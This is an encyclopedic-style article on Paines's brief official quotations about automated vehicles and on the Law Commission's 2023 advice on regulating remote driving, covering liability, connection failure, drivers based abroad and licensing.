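Paines commented publicly at each main stage of the automated vehicles review, and again in 2023 when the Law Commission advised the government on remote driving. His six known statements are all short quotations in official announcements. The first is in a 2018 government announcement, *Government to review driving laws in preparation for self-driving vehicles*. The Law Commission issued the other five, four of them jointly with the Scottish Law Commission.

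| Date | Occasion | Paines's words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2018 | Launch of the review | Automated vehicles could make British roads "even safer. Provided our laws are ready for them" |
| 8 November 2018 | First consultation | They "will have a transformative effect on how we take journeys" |
| 16 October 2019 | Second consultation | They have "the potential to revolutionise mass transit" |
| December 2020 | Third consultation | "it's vital that the public have confidence in this technology" |
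| 26 January 2022 | Joint report | "an unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance of automated vehicles" |
| 20 February 2023 | Remote driving advice | "we must address safety concerns through strong regulation" |

These quotations are better evidence of the Commission's message than of his own opinions. Press officers often draft such remarks for the named person to approve, and some of the wording looks like standard Commission phrasing. PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions open consultation into new rules for UK’s self-driving future* (2018) quotes Paines in November 2018 asking how the technology could "flourish whilst maintaining public safety". Two years later David Bartos, the Scottish commissioner, wanted rules that would protect the public "whilst allowing this technology to thrive". Still, Paines put his name to the quotations, so they show what he was willing to say for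 the Commission.

An answer to a parliamentary committee would be closer to a personal view, because witnesses respond to questions on the spot, though a commissioner would normally still be representing the Commission. No committee evidence, lecture, article or interview by Paines on vehicles has come to light. The UK House of Commons Transport Committee, which examined self-driving vehicles in 2022 and 2023, heard 19 witnesses in person, none of them from the Law Commission. Paines has also made no traceable public statement about artificial intelligence beyond vehicles.

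### Safety, responsibility, trust and access

On safety, Paines mostly restated the Commission's position. In March 2018 he said that automated vehicles had the potential to make roads safer, provided the law was ready. In its 2019 announcement, the Law Commission similarly predicted that driverless passenger services could substantially reduce road deaths, but it also listed problems that might follow without effective regulation. The Transport Committee was more cautious, concluding in September 2023 that greater safety "is not a given", because optimistic predictions often assume widespread use that is decades away, or count human error and ignore other risks.

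He went further in November 2018, when he predicted that automated vehicles would transform people's standard of living and the wider economy. The consultation was about legal rules, and the roads minister, Jesse Norman, used equally enthusiastic language in the same announcement. The remark may therefore reflect the occasion more than a considered view of the economics.

Paines said least about who should be held responsible when a vehicle goes wrong. In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, he said that the recommendations would "clarify legal liability", and left the details to the joint report. His quoted remarks do not show how convincing he found the Commissions' case for replacing the criminal courts with a regulator.

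He spoke more directly about public trust. In *Comprehensive regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles proposed to Government*, the Law Commission's announcement of the third consultation, he followed his remark about public confidence with a promise that the framework would allow safe deployment, and added that flexible rules would keep up with the technology. In 2022 he again linked public acceptance to safety checks. The government gave the Transport Committee some evidence for that link, saying its research had identified two main influences on public opinion, evidence of safety and how the vehicles were regulated and overseen.

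Promoting public acceptance is an odd aim for a review that took no position on whether automation was good, and it was the closest Paines came to advocacy. In the same announcement, the transport minister, Trudy Harrison, spoke of building public confidence. A more charitable reading is that Paines wanted the public to accept the vehicles because they had passed proper checks, which would fit the Commissions' recommendations.

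Paines described better access as a benefit in 2019, and in 2022 he wanted it "prioritised from the outset", especially for older and disabled people. Both remarks matched the Commissions' position, but the 2019 one left out the risks. The Commissions expected cheaper driverless services to help older and disabled people on low incomes travel more. They also warned that people who need a driver to help them into the vehicle, or to accompany them from their front door, could lose out. The Transport Committee heard a further concern that a vehicle's sensors might be less able to detect disabled people outside it.

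### How remote driving differs from self-driving

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle controls it over a wireless link. As early as August 1921, a radio operator in an army truck drove a car at a test base in Ohio from 30 metres behind. Companies now use remote driving in mines and warehouses and on farms, and some want to use it on public roads.

In 2022 the Department for Transport asked the Law Commission to explain the existing law on remote driving and consider reforms. The Commission published an issues paper that June and received 41 responses. Its advice, *Remote Driving* (2023), covers England and Wales and had the same lead lawyers as the joint report.

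The matter was becoming urgent. Two British companies, Imperium Drive and Trilvee, were testing a service in which drivers in a control centre would deliver hire cars to customers, who would then drive them in the ordinary way. This would avoid the cost of returning a delivery driver to base. The Law Commission reported that both companies still had a safety driver in the car but hoped to do without one by the end of 2023. The Hamburg city authorities had already allowed the German company Vay to run trials in one district with nobody in the car.

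The Commission treated a person as a driver if they steered, braked or accelerated, or if they monitored the road so that they could intervene immediately for safety. Someone in a control room ready to brake a car that steers itself therefore counted as its driver. The Commission's proposals covered only driving "beyond line-of-sight", where the driver relies on cameras or other aids to see the road. They excluded features such as remote parking, in which the driver stands within six metres of the car.

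A remote assistant gives a self-driving vehicle information or advice but does not drive it. For example, a car might stop because it cannot identify an object in its lane. The assistant tells it that the object is an empty bag, and the car decides how to proceed. But advising can be very hard to distinguish from driving. If an assistant tells a car to stop, and the car changes lane and pulls over by itself, the assistant has not driven it. If the car simply brakes where it is, the Commission thought this was indistinguishable from the assistant pressing the brake.

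The Commission therefore wanted the same licensing and compensation rules to cover both roles when one company used both. In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), the American law professor Matthew Wansley argues that both roles are critical to safety, and notes that a surge in requests for help could overwhelm the people answering them.

### Gaps in the law and risks on the road

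No British law expressly requires a driver to be inside the vehicle, but some rules assume it. The Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986 require drivers to be properly in control of the vehicle and to have a "full view" of what is in front of them. They also forbid leaving a vehicle on a road without a licensed driver attending it, unless the engine is off and the parking brake is on. It is unclear whether a video feed provides a full view, or whether someone in a distant control centre is attending the vehicle.

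This uncertainty could deter a careful company, while a less careful one could start a service as long as its vehicles were not clearly unsafe. The law also places most of the responsibility on the individual driver, even when the fault lies with the company's equipment or management.

The most obvious danger is losing the connection. Mobile networks can delay a signal, and drivers may find a varying delay harder to cope with than a constant one. If the link fails completely, the car has to protect people by itself. The simplest system would brake while the car kept its current course, so on a bend it could cross into oncoming traffic. A better one would follow the lane and stop there, though another vehicle might hit it from behind. The most capable would find a safe place at the roadside, which requires much of a self-driving car's ability. Respondents disagreed about whether the law should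 require this, and the Commission preferred to make each company prove that its system was safe enough for the roads it used.

Remote driving poses problems even with a good connection. Drivers may misjudge distances on a flat screen, and they cannot feel ice through the steering wheel. They may also become detached from the consequences, as if playing a video game. After a collision, they cannot give first aid. Developers replied that trained and closely monitored professionals, working in comfortable control centres, would drive better than today's drivers. The Commission found "no clear answer", but thought remote driving might be safe enough in limited circumstances.

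Drivers based abroad would create a different problem. During the project someone suggested that companies might put control centres in Estonia or Belarus, where wages are lower. If a driver there appeared to be drunk, British authorities could not identify and breathalyse them before they sobered up. They could not inspect the control centre either, and extradition would be slow and uncertain. Most respondents who addressed the issue wanted to ban driving from abroad until an international agreement on enforcement was in place, and the Commission agreed.

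### Short-term and long-term measures

Ministers could have acted quickly by amending the 1986 regulations, without a new Act of Parliament. The Commission advised them to prohibit remote driving beyond line of sight unless a safety driver was in the vehicle. A company that wanted to remove the safety driver would need a Vehicle Special Order, a permission the government had already used for electric scooter trials. The company would have to submit a safety case to the Vehicle Certification Agency and could not use drivers based abroad. Trials could earn money by carrying goods or delivering hire cars, but the Commission urged caution about carrying passengers.

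It acknowledged that these measures would be weak. Officials would have few powers to inspect control centres, and penalties for breaking the conditions would be low and would require a prosecution. In the longer term, it proposed a new Act requiring a licensed organisation to oversee all remote driving beyond line of sight. A no-user-in-charge operator could include remote driving in its existing licence, while other companies would need a separate licence as an Entity for Remote Driving Operation. The regulator could inspect control centres, impose financial penalties and withdraw licences. Driving a vehicle on British roads from abroad would become a crime, and the police could stop and seize the vehicle.

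Suppose a remote driver is delivering an empty hire car when the connection fails on a bend. The car brakes but carries straight on, crosses the centre line and injures a motorcyclist. Under ordinary negligence law the motorcyclist would have to prove who was at fault, while the driver, the company, the network provider and the software developer might all blame one another. Even after winning against one of them, the motorcyclist might have to pay the others' legal costs.

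Under the Commission's long-term scheme, the company's insurer would pay without proof of fault, as the 2018 Act already requires for self-driving vehicles. The driver would have a defence to prosecution if a competent and careful driver in the same position could not have avoided the offence. The regulator could penalise the company instead.

The insurance would also have to cover harm caused by hackers and terrorists who took control of a vehicle. At present motor insurers share the cost of compensating victims of terrorism involving vehicles, and the Commission did not want all motorists to bear this new risk. But insurers' liability for personal injury is unlimited, so companies might struggle to buy cover for large fleets. The Commission suggested that the government might have to become the insurer of last resort, leaving taxpayers with part of the risk.

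### Paines's comments and the government's response

Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Paines calling remote driving "an exciting technology" that needed strong regulation before remotely operated cars appeared on UK roads. The Commission took the same position, though he sounded more enthusiastic than its advice, which called the remote operation of automated vehicles "a step into the unknown". In TechInformed's *Remote driving tech will need robust regulation warns UK Law Commission*, he added that the government could fill some of the gaps with its existing powers and set up full regulation later. He also wanted it to encourage companies to innovate.

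Jesse Norman, by then back at the transport department, promised to consider the recommendations "carefully". In August 2026 the Law Commission's project page, *Remote driving*, still described acceptance of the advice as a decision for the government. It recorded no response, though the Commission may not have updated it. The 2024 Act does provide for licensing no-user-in-charge operators, one of the two kinds of company that the Commission wanted to regulate.
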